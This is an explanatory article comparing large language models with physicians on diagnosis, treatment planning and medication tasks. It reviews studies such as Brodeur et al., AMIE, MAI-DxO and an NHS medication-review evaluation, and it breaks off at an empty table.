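# AI and physicians compared on diagnosis, treatment and medicines

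## How diagnosis, treatment and medication skills are tested

Large language models are AI systems that learn from text and answer in text. Given a description of a patient, they can list the likely diseases, propose tests and treatment, and draft a prescription. Since 2024 researchers have been comparing their answers with those of physicians. Most comparisons use vignettes, which are written patient cases edited for teaching or testing. Some use simulated consultations, which medical schools call OSCEs, in which actors play the patients and examiners score the clinician or the model. A few use real patients. The models usually do better than physicians on diagnosis. On medicines the results are mixed, and researchers disagree about whether a real gap exists, what causes it and whether newer models have closed it. They disagree partly because the studies defined the skill and marked the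 answers differently.

### One patient, three skills

Mrs Hale, an invented patient, is 82, weighs 57 kg and lives alone. For two weeks she has been tired and short of breath, with a fluttering feeling in her chest. Her physician draws up a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of possible causes: atrial fibrillation (an irregular heart rhythm that can lead to a stroke), heart failure, anaemia, an overactive thyroid and a chest infection. An electrocardiogram then shows atrial fibrillation. The work up to this point is diagnosis, which is convenient to test because there is an answer that doesn't depend on what Mrs Hale would like or what her pharmacy stocks.

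The physician now has to decide whether to prescribe a blood thinner, which would lower Mrs Hale's risk of stroke but raise her risk of bleeding, and she fell last winter. Warfarin, the older option, needs regular blood tests, and she has no easy way to reach the clinic. Other decisions include whether to slow her heart, what else to test and when to see her again. These decisions require management reasoning, which Cook, Stephenson and colleagues (2022), in *Management reasoning scripts*, describe as combining clinical findings and medical knowledge with the patient's preferences and circumstances to decide on treatment, further testing, follow-up and the use of limited resources. They also point to "the absence of a single best solution". Some writers go further and argue that management differs from diagnosis in kind, as when surgery and watchful waiting are both defensible for an early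 prostate cancer.

Deciding how to manage a patient's condition can be hard even when the diagnosis is certain. *Categorizing Patients in a Forced-Choice Triad Task* gives the example of a woman with poorly controlled diabetes for whom all the biomedical evidence favours several insulin injections a day. But she lives alone with little family support, and her arthritis is too severe for her to inject herself.

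The last stage is the prescription. A medication task is any task about drugs, from recalling a fact to reviewing everything a patient takes. These tasks overlap with management reasoning, since both include choosing a drug, but some require no judgement, such as knowing which strengths a tablet comes in.

### Five kinds of medication task

Suppose Mrs Hale's physician leans towards apixaban, a newer blood thinner that needs no routine clotting tests. Five different questions follow.

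| Medication task | The question for Mrs Hale |
|---|---|
| Recall of drug facts | Which tablet strengths does apixaban come in? |
| Dose calculation | Is the standard 5 mg twice a day right for her? |
| Interaction check | Can she take it with the ibuprofen she buys for her knees? |
| Regimen choice | Apixaban, warfarin or neither, and what should slow her heart? |
| Full medication review | Of the nine medicines on her list, which should stop, change or stay? |

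The recall question can be answered from the label alone. Answering the dose question also requires the patient's details. For atrial fibrillation, the US label halves the dose when a patient meets two of three conditions: being aged 80 or over, weighing 60 kg or less, and having a raised creatinine level in the blood. Mrs Hale meets the first two, so she should get 2.5 mg twice a day. A model could recite the rule correctly and still miss her weight in the notes. The interaction check is more direct because the drugs to compare are named, and ibuprofen adds to the bleeding risk. Choosing a regimen again involves considering her falls and her lack of a lift to the clinic.

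In a full review, the reviewer isn't told what is wrong, or whether anything is. They might have to notice that Mrs Hale's cold remedy contains the same acetaminophen she already takes for pain. Yang, Bian and colleagues (2025) use this kind of overlap as their example of "therapeutic duplication" in *Human-Level and Beyond*, which sorts common prescription errors into 14 types to build a test called RxBench. The number of drug pairs to check also grows faster than the number of drugs. Two drugs make one pair, six make 15, and Mrs Hale's nine make 36. *Drug-drug interaction identification using large language models* accordingly split its 750 scenarios into sets of two drugs, three drugs and four to six drugs.

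So a good result on one of these tasks is weak evidence about the others. In *Large language models management of medications*, Henry, Xu and colleagues tested GPT-4o, a now-old OpenAI model, on three tasks in the summer of 2025. It listed every available US formulation correctly for 138 of 290 drugs. Of the 38 medication orders it wrote, six contained drug errors, including one for a 150 mg immediate-release bupropion tablet, which does not exist. Its interaction checks were right 54.7% of the time from memory and 69.2% with a web search. But on lists with no interactions, searching lowered the median share of correct answers from 100% to 40%. These figures are no guide to what current models can do, but they show how much one model's results can vary across closely related pharmacy tasks.

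Yang and colleagues cite a similar result from 2024, when Huang and colleagues compared GPT-4 with licensed pharmacists. GPT-4 scored 8.77 to the pharmacists' 9.50 on medication consultation, but only 5.23 to their 9.90 on prescription review.

### How researchers score the answers

Diagnosis tests mostly use top-k accuracy, the share of cases in which the correct diagnosis is among the first k on the list. Suppose a model lists possible diagnoses for five cases whose final diagnoses are known. It ranks the correct diagnosis first in two cases, fourth in another and ninth in another, and misses it in the last. Its top-1 accuracy is 2 out of 5, or 40%, and its top-10 accuracy is 4 out of 5, or 80%. Both figures are correct, so it matters which one a headline uses. List length also matters, because a physician who stops at three diagnoses has seven fewer chances to include the correct one than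 a ten-item list allows.

The gap also appears in real data. In *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024) tested o1-preview, an OpenAI model, on 143 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The model listed the correct diagnosis first in 52% of cases and somewhere on its list in 78.3%. Graders also have to decide what counts as correct, because "lymphoma" and a particular subtype of lymphoma are not quite the same answer. Brodeur and colleagues had two physicians grade each list on the Bond score, which runs from 0 (nothing close) to 5 (the exact diagnosis), and in several comparisons they counted a 4 or 5 as correct. *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (2025) also reports the average position of the correct diagnosis, which captures improvements that checking only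 the first answer or the top ten would miss.

Top-k accuracy does not measure the quality of the reasoning behind a diagnosis. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) scored accuracy and reasoning separately in 32 models. On average, the models scored 23 percentage points higher on diagnostic accuracy than on weighing the competing possibilities, which was the weakest skill for every model.

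Management is harder to mark because, as *Types of therapeutic errors in the management of osteoporosis* points out, it can be very difficult to call a treatment decision "correct" or "best". One solution is for physicians to agree beforehand on a rubric, which lists what a good answer should contain and attaches points to each item. For Mrs Hale, a rubric might give two points for offering a blood thinner and one each for asking about her falls, checking her kidneys and booking a follow-up visit. Brodeur and colleagues used five management vignettes with scoring that 25 physician experts had helped develop. In an earlier study of the same cases, physicians working with ordinary resources, such as reference works and internet searches, earned a median of 34% of the points. A rubric can list far more than a busy person writes down, so this score doesn't mean that physicians mishandle two patients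 in three. The percentages are useful mainly for comparing people and models that took the same test.

Another way is to have experts rate how appropriate the finished plan is. Liévin and colleagues (2026) used such ratings in *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* to assess plans from simulated consultations. Experts can give credit for a sensible plan that a rubric's writers did not foresee, but their ratings depend more on who gives them, so studies often use several raters and don't tell them whether a person or a model wrote the plan.

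Experts can also rate actions one at a time. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, a 2026 comment in *Nature Medicine*, describes a benchmark called NOHARM, in which experts rated 4,249 possible actions in 100 real cases that primary care physicians had sent to specialists. These ratings let scorers separate errors of omission (leaving out an action the patient needs) from errors of commission (recommending one that is inappropriate). In Mrs Hale's case, it would be an error of omission to give her no stroke protection without a good reason, and an error of commission to give her the full 5 mg dose.

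Checking tasks are scored on a different pair of measures, sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of patients with a problem whom the checker flags, and specificity is the share of patients without one whom it correctly doesn't flag. Each is close to useless without the other, since a system that flags everybody has perfect sensitivity. Even together, they can overstate how well a system performs. In *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025) ran a model over the records of 277 patients in the north-west of England and had an experienced clinician mark the results. Sensitivity was 100% and specificity 83.1%, but those figures only measure whether the model flagged the right patients. When Normand and colleagues also checked whether it had identified the right problems and proposed the right fix, it got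 everything right in 46.9% of patients.

### What the model is up against

A score also has to be compared with something, whether physicians, pharmacists, an expert's judgement of the model's output, or just an answer key.

Tests that compare AI directly with physicians best answer the question most people care about, but they were slow to arrive. Brodeur and colleagues wrote in 2024 that most studies of diagnosis and management by language models had lacked a physician baseline. In *Clinical AI Has Boomed*, Handler (2026) cites a review of more than 500 medical AI studies in which nearly half used exam-style questions and only 5% used real patient data. The test conditions also matter. In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) discuss a diagnosis study in which 21 physicians averaged 20%, and note that the physicians were generalists who could not use search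 engines or consult colleagues.

In tests of medication skills, AI is often compared with pharmacists, who are presumably harder to outperform than physicians because checking prescriptions is part of their job. Normand and colleagues did not have physicians or pharmacists do the same reviews as the model. Instead, a clinician judged the model's reviews and found nothing to correct in 46.9% of them. How often the clinician would find nothing to correct in a family doctor's reviews is unknown.

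With an answer key, the temptation is to read a low score as a sign that the model is worse than a physician. It isn't one. RxBench shows why. In its short-answer section the best of 18 models, a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.431 out of 1, which looks like a fail. But Yang and colleagues also gave a 100-item version to 27 hospital pharmacists, as a closed-book exam, and on the short answers the pharmacists averaged between 0.245 and 0.322 depending on seniority. The marking was severe: anyone who put the error in the wrong category got zero for the whole item, however good the proposed remedy. (The weakest models did score below every group of pharmacists.)

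The selection of questions can also lower scores. Liévin and colleagues built RxQA, a set of 600 multiple-choice questions drawn from US and British drug references and revised by pharmacists. They kept only questions that a Gemini model could not answer correctly without the drug's label, so a language model's unaided score is bound to be lower on this set than on drug questions in general. Probably few physicians could list every US formulation of 290 drugs from memory, but the GPT-4o study did not test any clinicians.

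### Where "jagged frontier" comes from

People often describe the unevenness of AI ability, in medicine and elsewhere, as a jagged frontier. The phrase comes from an experiment on management consultants. Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2023), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, recruited 758 of them at Boston Consulting Group and assigned them at random to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 plus some training in how to prompt it. About half the consultants spent their session on 18 tasks around launching a new shoe, such as brainstorming ideas, segmenting the market and drafting a press release. Those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks on average, worked 25.1% faster and produced work that graders scored more than 40% higher. (The later journal version of *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* puts the average quality gain at 32%.)

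The other half had to pick a company's most promising brand in a deliberately misleading business case. A spreadsheet seemed to contain everything they needed, but notes from interviews with insiders changed the answer. Of the consultants without AI, 84.5% got it right, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those with GPT-4 plus the training. Graders still found the AI users' recommendations more coherent.

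Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested the case beforehand to make sure that GPT-4 would do poorly on it. The experiment therefore shows that such tasks exist and that skilled people can fail to spot them, but not how common they are. Its claim is also about people using AI, whereas later writers, including Margondai and colleagues, apply the phrase to AI on its own, compared with human experts. The two comparisons can give different results, because a model might be poor at doses while the physician using it catches every error.

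Applied to medicine, the phrase means that a model can be good at one task and bad at another that looks about equally hard to a physician. Working out why Mrs Hale is breathless and sorting out her nine medicines could be such a pair. The phrase doesn't specify which tasks a model will be good at. In *MedKGEval* (2025), which tested eight models in multi-turn conversations with simulated patients, the models found diagnosis harder than medication advice. To show that the two skills differ in this way, a study would need to give both kinds of task to the same model and to comparable clinicians. Scores of 78% on a list of diagnoses and 0.43 on prescription review don't show such a difference, since the pharmacists scored even lower on the review.

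## The case that models diagnose better than physicians

Research groups at Harvard and Stanford, at Google, at Microsoft and in Dresden have each reported that a language model working alone diagnoses more accurately than physicians do. People who accept the claim point to how different the studies are. Each study has a weakness, but the weaknesses differ, so no single flaw explains all the results. Most of the models are also old. OpenAI released o1-preview, the model in the best-known study, in September 2024 and has replaced it several times since, so the published scores probably understate how well current models diagnose.

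The best-known study is *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, which Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) published in *Science* in April, following a 2024 preprint. Five of its six experiments concern diagnosis, with cases ranging from published puzzles to the records of emergency patients. The sixth concerns management and belongs to the argument about treatment.

### Puzzles from a medical journal

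The hardest cases come from the clinicopathological conferences that the *New England Journal of Medicine* prints. In each one, a physician receives the history, examination and test results of a real patient with a baffling illness, reasons towards a diagnosis in front of colleagues, and then learns the answer, often from a pathologist. In 1959 Robert Ledley and Lee Lusted argued in *Science* that complex cases were the right test for a diagnostic computer, and developers have tested such programs on these conferences ever since.

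o1-preview listed the correct diagnosis in 78.3% of 143 cases from these conferences. When graders also counted lists with a very close or potentially helpful diagnosis, the share rose to 97.9%, or all but three cases. On 70 cases that an earlier study had used to test GPT-4, o1-preview gave an exact or very close diagnosis in 88.6%, compared with 72.9% for GPT-4.

Because o1-preview was trained on much of the internet, its training data may have included these cases and their answers. Brodeur and colleagues tested whether this raised its score by comparing cases from before and after the training data ended. The model listed the correct diagnosis in 79.8% of the earlier cases and 73.5% of the later ones. The drop could easily be due to chance (P = 0.59), so memorization can't explain most of the score, though a test on 143 cases would miss a small benefit from it.

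Scores like these are only as good as the grading. Two physicians graded the lists, and they agreed on 120 of the 143. Raw agreement can mislead when one grade is much commoner than the rest, because two raters who hand out the same grade nearly every time will often match by luck. Researchers therefore also report a statistic called kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

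A kappa of 0 means the raters agreed no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means they always agreed. Kappa for the diagnosis lists was 0.66, which is usually considered substantial agreement.

The correction for chance agreement matters more in a companion test, which asked o1-preview to name the next test to order in 136 of the cases. The graders judged its choice exactly right in 87.5% and unhelpful in 1.5%. They agreed with each other 87% of the time, yet kappa was only 0.26. If each grader independently called 90% of the answers right and 10% wrong, they would agree by chance on 82% of cases (81% where both said "right" and 1% where both said "wrong"). Agreement of 87% is only slightly higher than that, and the formula gives a kappa of 0.28. The low kappa therefore mostly reflects how rarely the model gave a bad answer, which also left the graders few chances to show they could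 recognise one.

No physicians worked through all 143 cases for the study, so there is no physicians' score to compare with the 78.3%. The human comparison comes from *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*, which McDuff and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025. Twenty clinicians worked on 302 conference cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Two clinicians read each case and first wrote a differential diagnosis unaided. One could then use search engines and standard medical references, and the other had those plus a Google model tuned for diagnosis, from its AMIE line of systems.

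Without assistance, the clinicians had the correct diagnosis among their first ten in 33.6% of cases, compared with 59.1% for the model alone. Clinicians who used search and reference works reached 44.4%, and those who also had the model reached 51.7%. Oddly, physicians who could see the model's list did worse than the model did alone, a result that recurs in trials of AI-assisted physicians.

Brodeur and colleagues compared o1-preview with physicians on the 101 cases that both studies had used, and o1-preview had higher top-1 and top-10 accuracy. The overall scores, 78.3% for o1-preview and 33.6% for the clinicians, are not directly comparable because the two studies used different selections of cases. A common complaint about such comparisons is that the physicians could not look anything up, but in McDuff's study some could, and the model was still about 15 percentage points ahead of them.

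### Showing the reasoning

A model could list the correct diagnosis through a lucky association, so Brodeur and colleagues also tested how well o1-preview explains its reasoning. They used 20 teaching cases from NEJM Healer, the journal's collection of virtual patients. Two physicians scored the write-ups on R-IDEA, a ten-point scale based on whether they summarize and interpret the findings, rank the possible diagnoses, and explain both the leading diagnosis and the alternatives.

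The model earned full marks on 78 of 80 write-ups, compared with 47 of 80 for GPT-4, 28 of 80 for attending physicians (fully trained specialists) and 16 of 72 for residents (physicians still in training). The two graders agreed on 79 of the model's 80 scores. This is the widest gap in the study, and it probably overstates the model's advantage. R-IDEA measures documentation, and fatigue doesn't limit how much a language model writes. A busy physician can reason well about why pneumonia is unlikely without writing it down.

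One of the study's weaker results, from the same teaching cases, concerns "cannot-miss" diagnoses, such as a tear in the aorta in a patient with chest pain. If a clinician doesn't think of one at first, the patient may die before anyone reconsiders. Brodeur and colleagues measured the share of these diagnoses that each list included when the patient first arrived. The median for o1-preview was 92%, which was not significantly higher than the figure for GPT-4, the attending physicians or the residents. With 16 to 18 responses in each group, the comparison could have detected only a big difference. Still, the study found no lead in the part of diagnosis where one would matter most to patients.

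A second weak result came from six "landmark" cases, so called because they come from a well-known 1994 evaluation of diagnostic computer programs. Researchers have kept the cases private since then, so no model can have memorised them. On these cases, o1-preview earned a median of 97% of the available points. In an earlier trial of the same cases, GPT-4 alone earned 92% and generalist physicians with ordinary resources earned 74%.

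After adjusting for repeated answers to the same cases, Brodeur and colleagues estimated that the model led those physicians by 20.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.4 to 40.9, P = 0.055). If the model and the physicians were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large between 5 and 6 times in 100, just above the conventional limit of 5. This does not show that they were equally good, because the interval fits a lead of 40 points about as well as it fits no lead. Six cases with one model answer each are too few to support a firm conclusion, and the two graders agreed only moderately (kappa 0.42).

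### Putting numbers on a diagnosis

Physicians also have to judge how likely a disease is before and after a test, and people are often bad at judging the likelihood after a test. If 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease, a test with a sensitivity and a specificity of 90% flags 90 of the 100 sick patients and 90 of the 900 healthy ones. A patient who tests positive therefore has a 50% chance of having the disease, but many people guess about 90%.

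Brodeur and colleagues tested o1-preview on five primary care cases of this type that an earlier study had given to 553 practitioners: 290 residents, 202 attending physicians and 61 nurse practitioners or physician assistants. An expert panel had worked out reference probabilities from the literature. Overall, o1-preview was about as accurate as GPT-4, or slightly better. In one case, its estimate of the chance of cardiac ischaemia (a shortage of blood to the heart muscle) after a test result was much closer to the reference probability than those of GPT-4 or the clinicians.

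The clinicians' estimates were also far more scattered than either model's. This is to be expected, because repeated answers from one model naturally cluster more tightly than answers from 553 people with different training and experience, whether or not they are accurate. The scatter is still a problem for patients, because the estimate a patient gets depends on who is on duty.

### Seventy-six emergency patients

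All the evidence so far comes from cases edited for teaching or publication. For their last experiment, Brodeur and colleagues used the unedited text of records from 76 randomly selected emergency patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a teaching hospital in Boston. o1, GPT-4o and two attending physicians in internal medicine each listed up to five diagnoses at three points, using only the record up to that point. The points were triage on arrival, the first assessment by an emergency physician, and admission to a ward or intensive care. The limit of five removes the advantage a model gets from writing long lists.

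Two other attending physicians then graded the lists on the Bond scale. The table gives the share with an exact or very close diagnosis.

| Point in the visit | o1 | First physician | Second physician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Emergency physician's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At triage, the model correctly diagnosed 51 of the 76 patients, while the two physicians correctly diagnosed 42 and 38. The differences were statistically significant at the first two assessment points. By admission, the better physician trailed the model by only two patients.

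The graders did not know who or what had written each list. Otherwise, a physician who distrusted or admired AI could have biased the scores. Brodeur and colleagues tested the blinding by asking the graders to guess the source. One answered "can't tell" for 83.6% of the lists and the other for 94.4%. The first grader identified the source correctly 15.2% of the time and the second 3.1%.

Those percentages seem to be shares of all the lists. If so, nearly all of the first grader's guesses were right, since that grader guessed on only 16.4% of lists. Some lists evidently did have a recognisable style, but too few for prejudice in either direction to have produced the gap at triage, unless the grader also had suspicions that they didn't report.

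Grading was harder than it was for the journal cases. The two physicians gave the same score to 54% of the lists, with a kappa of 0.51. The kappa probably gives partial credit for near misses, since 54% exact agreement could hardly produce a value that high on the plain formula. This much disagreement is a reason to distrust any one patient's score, but less of a reason to distrust the overall ranking, because random differences between blinded graders tend to make a gap in performance look smaller.

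The result is limited evidence about physicians in general, because the model was compared with only two, and their scores differed. Depending on the stage, the first trailed the model by 3 to 12 percentage points and the second by 12 to 20. Both specialised in internal medicine, whereas triage is part of emergency medicine, and they read about the patients without seeing them. Brodeur and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept, and note that emergency staff are often less concerned with naming the disease than with deciding who needs attention first, what to do immediately and where the patient should go.

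This remains the hardest of their experiments to dismiss, because it used real, messy records and patients who were not chosen for being interesting. The model could not have memorised the answers, and its lead was largest when the least information was available.

### Models that take the history themselves

In all of these tests, someone else had already questioned the patient. A physician's skill lies partly in knowing what to ask, and a model that diagnoses well from a finished record might be very bad at questioning a patient to produce one.

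Tu and colleagues tested this in *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*, which appeared in *Nature* in 2025 alongside the paper by McDuff and colleagues. They trained a version of AMIE partly on simulated consultations in which models played the doctor, the patient and a critic. They then ran a randomised crossover study in which actors played patients in 159 scenarios drawn from Canada, Britain and India. Each actor had two text conversations, one with AMIE and the other with one of 20 primary care physicians, without knowing which was which.

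AMIE's diagnoses were more accurate than the physicians'. Specialist physicians who read the conversations rated AMIE better on 30 of 32 measures, and the actors preferred it on 25 of 26, which included politeness and whether they felt listened to. The actors' ratings should be read with some caution, because the physicians compared with AMIE had to use a chat window, where AMIE had the obvious advantage of writing quickly and having no other patients.

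In the same study, Tu and colleagues also had AMIE diagnose from transcripts of the physicians' conversations. It did about as well as it had from its own conversations. Apparently, the physicians had drawn out enough information to reach the correct answer, and AMIE's diagnostic lead came from making better use of it.

Text chat leaves out what a clinician can see. Saab and colleagues, in *Nature Medicine* (2026), extended AMIE so that it could request and interpret skin photographs, electrocardiograms and documents during the conversation. In 105 scenarios with actors, specialists again rated it above primary care physicians on diagnostic accuracy and on most other measures (29 of 32 general measures and seven of nine on the use of images, according to the 2025 preprint). These results weaken one objection to the work of Brodeur and colleagues, who acknowledge that their study covered only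 text and that existing research had found models more limited with other kinds of input. Interpreting uploaded images is still far short of a physical examination.

Google both built AMIE and ran these studies, but Jakob Nikolas Kather's group in Dresden has a result from outside the large AI companies. In *Nature* in 2026, Ferber and colleagues describe MIRA, an agent that works up a case in steps while a second AI agent plays the patient. MIRA reached the correct diagnosis in 87.8% of 311 cases, compared with 78.1% for physicians. This lead of about ten points is much smaller than those on the journal puzzles, and it may be more typical of cases that physicians can mostly solve.

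### Ordering tests under a budget

Microsoft's MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) has produced the largest gap between AI and physicians, and it has the most elaborate design. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) described it in a preprint, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, and *Science* published the peer-reviewed version on 22 October 2026.

Nori and colleagues turned 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into a game. The player, human or machine, first sees two or three sentences about a patient. One case opens with a 29-year-old woman in hospital with a sore throat, and swelling and bleeding around a tonsil. The player can then ask questions and order tests before committing to a diagnosis, which ends the game.

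A separate language model, the Gatekeeper, has the full case file and releases a finding only when the player asks for it. It refuses vague requests such as "blood work" but gives results for a specific blood test. Players often ordered tests that the real physicians had never done. At first the Gatekeeper replied that these were not available, but that revealed which lines of inquiry were unproductive, so Nori and colleagues had it make up plausible results consistent with the case. Physicians who reviewed 508 of its replies found eight that looked questionable and none that revealed the diagnosis.

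Each test is charged at the price published by a large American health system, and each round of questions is charged as a $300 visit. Without these charges, a participant could order every scan until one revealed the diagnosis.

MAI-DxO plays the game by having a single language model act out a panel of five doctors. In each round:

1. One role keeps a list of the three most likely diagnoses, with a probability for each, and updates the probabilities after every new finding.
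2. A second proposes up to three tests, choosing those that would best separate the leading candidates.
3. A third argues against the favourite. It looks for findings that don't fit and suggests tests that could prove the panel wrong.
4. A fourth watches the spending, proposes cheaper tests that would give the same information and vetoes expensive ones that are unlikely to reveal much.
5. A fifth checks that the named tests exist and that the panel has not contradicted itself.

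The panel debates whether to ask a question, order tests or, if it is certain enough, give a diagnosis. In the budgeted version, before the panel orders any tests, a separate call to a language model estimates the price of each one and compares what the panel has already spent with a maximum. The panel can then cancel tests that no longer seem worth the price. The next round begins once the Gatekeeper replies.

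In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had swallowed hand sanitiser. Without the panel, OpenAI's o3 model fixed on antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan and other expensive tests, and got the diagnosis wrong after spending $3,431. With the panel, the same model considered in its first round which toxic substances a patient might come across in a hospital. When asked about hand sanitiser, the patient admitted drinking it, and a targeted blood test confirmed the diagnosis. The total cost was $795.

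In the published version, MAI-DxO diagnosed 83% of the complex cases correctly, according to EconoTimes in *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians with textbooks and online references diagnosed 36%, and physicians without them 22%. A setup of MAI-DxO tuned to save money reached 81%, at less than half the estimated cost of the systems Microsoft compared it with.

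The two figures for physicians address the main criticism of the preprint, which is the source of the widely quoted 20% average. Nori and colleagues had barred their 21 physicians, 17 in primary care and four hospital generalists, from using outside resources, including search engines, language models and other online medical information. The ban was sensible because the cases are on the internet and a good search could have turned up the answer, but no physician works under that restriction in practice. Restoring access to reference works raised the physicians' score by 14 points, a large relative increase, but left a gap of 47 points.

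Microsoft still compared its system with physicians working alone, without specialists or colleagues to consult. In practice, a generalist who met one of these patients would refer them. Nori and colleagues acknowledge this, and ask whether a system that covers every specialty should be compared with one doctor or a whole hospital team. Nobody has compared it with a team on these cases. The study therefore shows that MAI-DxO far outperforms a generalist working alone on problems that generalists don't usually have to solve by themselves.

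For that reason the second half of the published benchmark may be more informative. It uses more typical cases from an emergency department, on which MAI-DxO scored 80% and the physicians 47%. Nori and colleagues had pointed out that none of the original cases involved a patient who was healthy or had only a trivial condition, so nobody could use them to measure how often a system finds a disease that isn't there. The emergency cases partly address this limitation, but most of those patients presumably have something wrong with them too.

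The underlying model, o3, accounted for most of the panel's accuracy. In the preprint, o3 alone was right in 78.6% of cases and spent an average of $7,850 on tests. The standard panel raised accuracy to 81.9%, an improvement that could have been due to chance, and cut the average cost to $4,735. One budgeted version reached 79.9% for about $2,400, less than the $2,963 that the physicians spent. Weaker models gained much more accuracy from the panel than o3 did.

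Dmytro Syzov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian site InternetUA, notes that much of the improvement came from stronger underlying models, with the best results from OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The panel brought limited gains in emergency cases, according to Begeek's *DxO* (2026). These findings support the argument that models diagnose well, because the ability doesn't depend on one company's scaffolding and has grown as general-purpose models have improved.

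Language models also ran the game and graded the diagnoses, which is a reason for some caution. The grader was o3, and the best version of the player in the preprint also used o3. To check the grading, physicians graded 56 diagnoses by MAI-DxO and 56 by humans. They agreed strongly with o3 on both sets, with kappas of 0.70 and 0.87. In four of the five disagreements, the physicians thought o3 had been too strict.

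### Why diagnosis may suit these models

The simplest explanation is that models can recall more diseases than a physician can. Medicine is too large for one person to learn, so physicians divide it up. Nori and colleagues argue that a language model combines a generalist's breadth with a specialist's depth. Physicians cannot diagnose a disease they don't think of, and the journal's conferences include many diseases that most doctors will never see.

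Two details from the Microsoft work fit this explanation. Weaker models spent less on tests and did worse, because they thought of fewer possible diseases and so never ordered the test that would have revealed the right one. Reference works helped the physicians only partly, since a textbook is most useful to someone who already suspects what to look up.

A second possible explanation is pattern matching. Case reports, textbooks and discharge summaries contain an enormous number of patient descriptions followed by the diagnosis, so learning to predict this text is similar to learning to diagnose. The transcript experiment by Tu and colleagues supports this explanation, because AMIE's advantage came from interpreting information rather than collecting it. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* also supports it. The paper found that models are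 much better at naming the diagnosis than at weighing the alternatives, as one would expect if they rely more on recognising cases than on reasoning through them. The near-perfect R-IDEA scores are hard to reconcile with this explanation, unless they mainly reflect how well the notes are organised.

The emergency results also support this. The model o1 had its biggest lead at triage, where recognising a disease from little information is most valuable. At admission, the better physician was less than three points behind. By then the staff have done the tests and written down what they think, so much of the answer is already in the record.

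The third reason is that a diagnosis has a single answer that someone can check. This helps during development, because companies improve reasoning models such as o1 partly by rewarding correct answers, which works best where correctness is easy to establish. It also helps when the system is running. In one version of MAI-DxO, several panels work on the same case independently and another panel picks the best of their diagnoses, which raised accuracy in the preprint to 85.5%. That choice is well defined when one of the diagnoses is right, whereas choosing a treatment plan for Mrs Hale, who might reasonably prefer any of several, would require some idea of what she wants.

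No experiment has separated these overlapping explanations, but they imply different results for medicines. If breadth of recall were the only explanation, models should be excellent at drug facts, which are listed in reference books and rarely depend on the patient. If checkable answers matter most, models should do well at calculating doses and worse at choosing a regimen.

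## The case that models lag on medicines and treatment

In *Dr. ChatGPT is Getting Remarkably Good at Diagnosing Health Problems*, Parsons (2026) grants that models can match or beat physicians at naming the disease, but he does not want them to choose the treatment. Parsons is an associate professor of medicine at the University of Virginia who studies how doctors learn to manage patients. He writes that "Diagnosis categorizes, but management prioritizes," and he thinks treatment takes a different kind of reasoning.

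According to Parsons, experienced doctors carry "illness scripts", mental summaries of what a disease looks like, who tends to get it and how it progresses. They diagnose largely by matching the patient to a script. Parsons isn't surprised that models are good at this, because they also work by matching patterns. Management is harder to do by matching patterns because several options may be reasonable, and the doctor has to rank them for the particular patient.

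### Two men with the same cancer

Parsons illustrates the point with two men, Marcus and Tomás. Both are 68 and have just learned that they have a slow-growing cancer confined to the prostate. Each could have surgery or radiation now, at some risk of incontinence and sexual problems, or he could have regular tests and biopsies and treat the cancer only if it grows. In a long-term study that Parsons cites, fewer than 3 in 100 men died of prostate cancer within 15 years whichever option they took, though the cancer was about twice as likely to spread in men who were monitored.

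Marcus is otherwise healthy, so his tumour has time to become dangerous. He can't bear to leave it there and chooses treatment. Tomás has advanced heart failure, which threatens him sooner than the cancer does, and he once saw radiation leave a friend diminished. His longtime doctor recommends monitoring. A model could give both men the same statistics, but Parsons argues that it would lack information about what they had been through and which risks they would accept.

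This argument is persuasive about what a good decision requires but less so about models, because the two men's cases differ mainly in information that a model could get. A doctor meeting Tomás for the first time that morning would have to ask to learn about his friend, and a model can ask too. It could also read about his heart failure in his notes. The stronger claim, that a model would weigh the relevant facts badly even if it had them, needs evidence from patients with complicated records.

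### Medication reviews for 277 NHS patients

The most detailed evidence of this kind comes from Normand and colleagues' study of medication reviews in NHS primary care, in which the model got everything right for only 46.9% of patients. The NHS lacks the capacity to do as many of these reviews as it aims to, so a model that could do them well would be useful.

Normand and colleagues tested gpt-oss-120b, a model that OpenAI released in August 2025 for anyone to download. It read each patient's record and returned a list of problems, the evidence for each and a plan of action. It could not consult drug references or guidelines. The records came from a database of 2.1 million adults in Cheshire and Merseyside. They held coded entries such as diagnoses, prescriptions and test results, but not the free-text notes in which doctors explain what they are doing and why.

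The sample deliberately included many difficult patients. A hundred had triggered one of ten established warning rules, such as the rule against giving a beta-blocker to someone with asthma. Another hundred had triggered no rule but resembled the first group in age, sex, number of prescriptions and recent contact with their family doctor. The last hundred came from the wider population that had triggered no rule, and the model had flagged half of them. Normand and colleagues then dropped 23 patients, mostly because their data were poor.

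The researchers had hoped to take the correct answers from patient records, expecting a patient's medicines to change soon after a review that found a problem. But 30.8% of medicines changed within three months of a review that recorded a problem, almost the same as the 30.2% that changed after a review that recorded none. So they asked a clinician with expertise in medication safety, who had not helped build the system, to judge the model's answers instead. The clinician saw the same record as the model, along with the model's answer, and judged the answer at three levels.

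| Level | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
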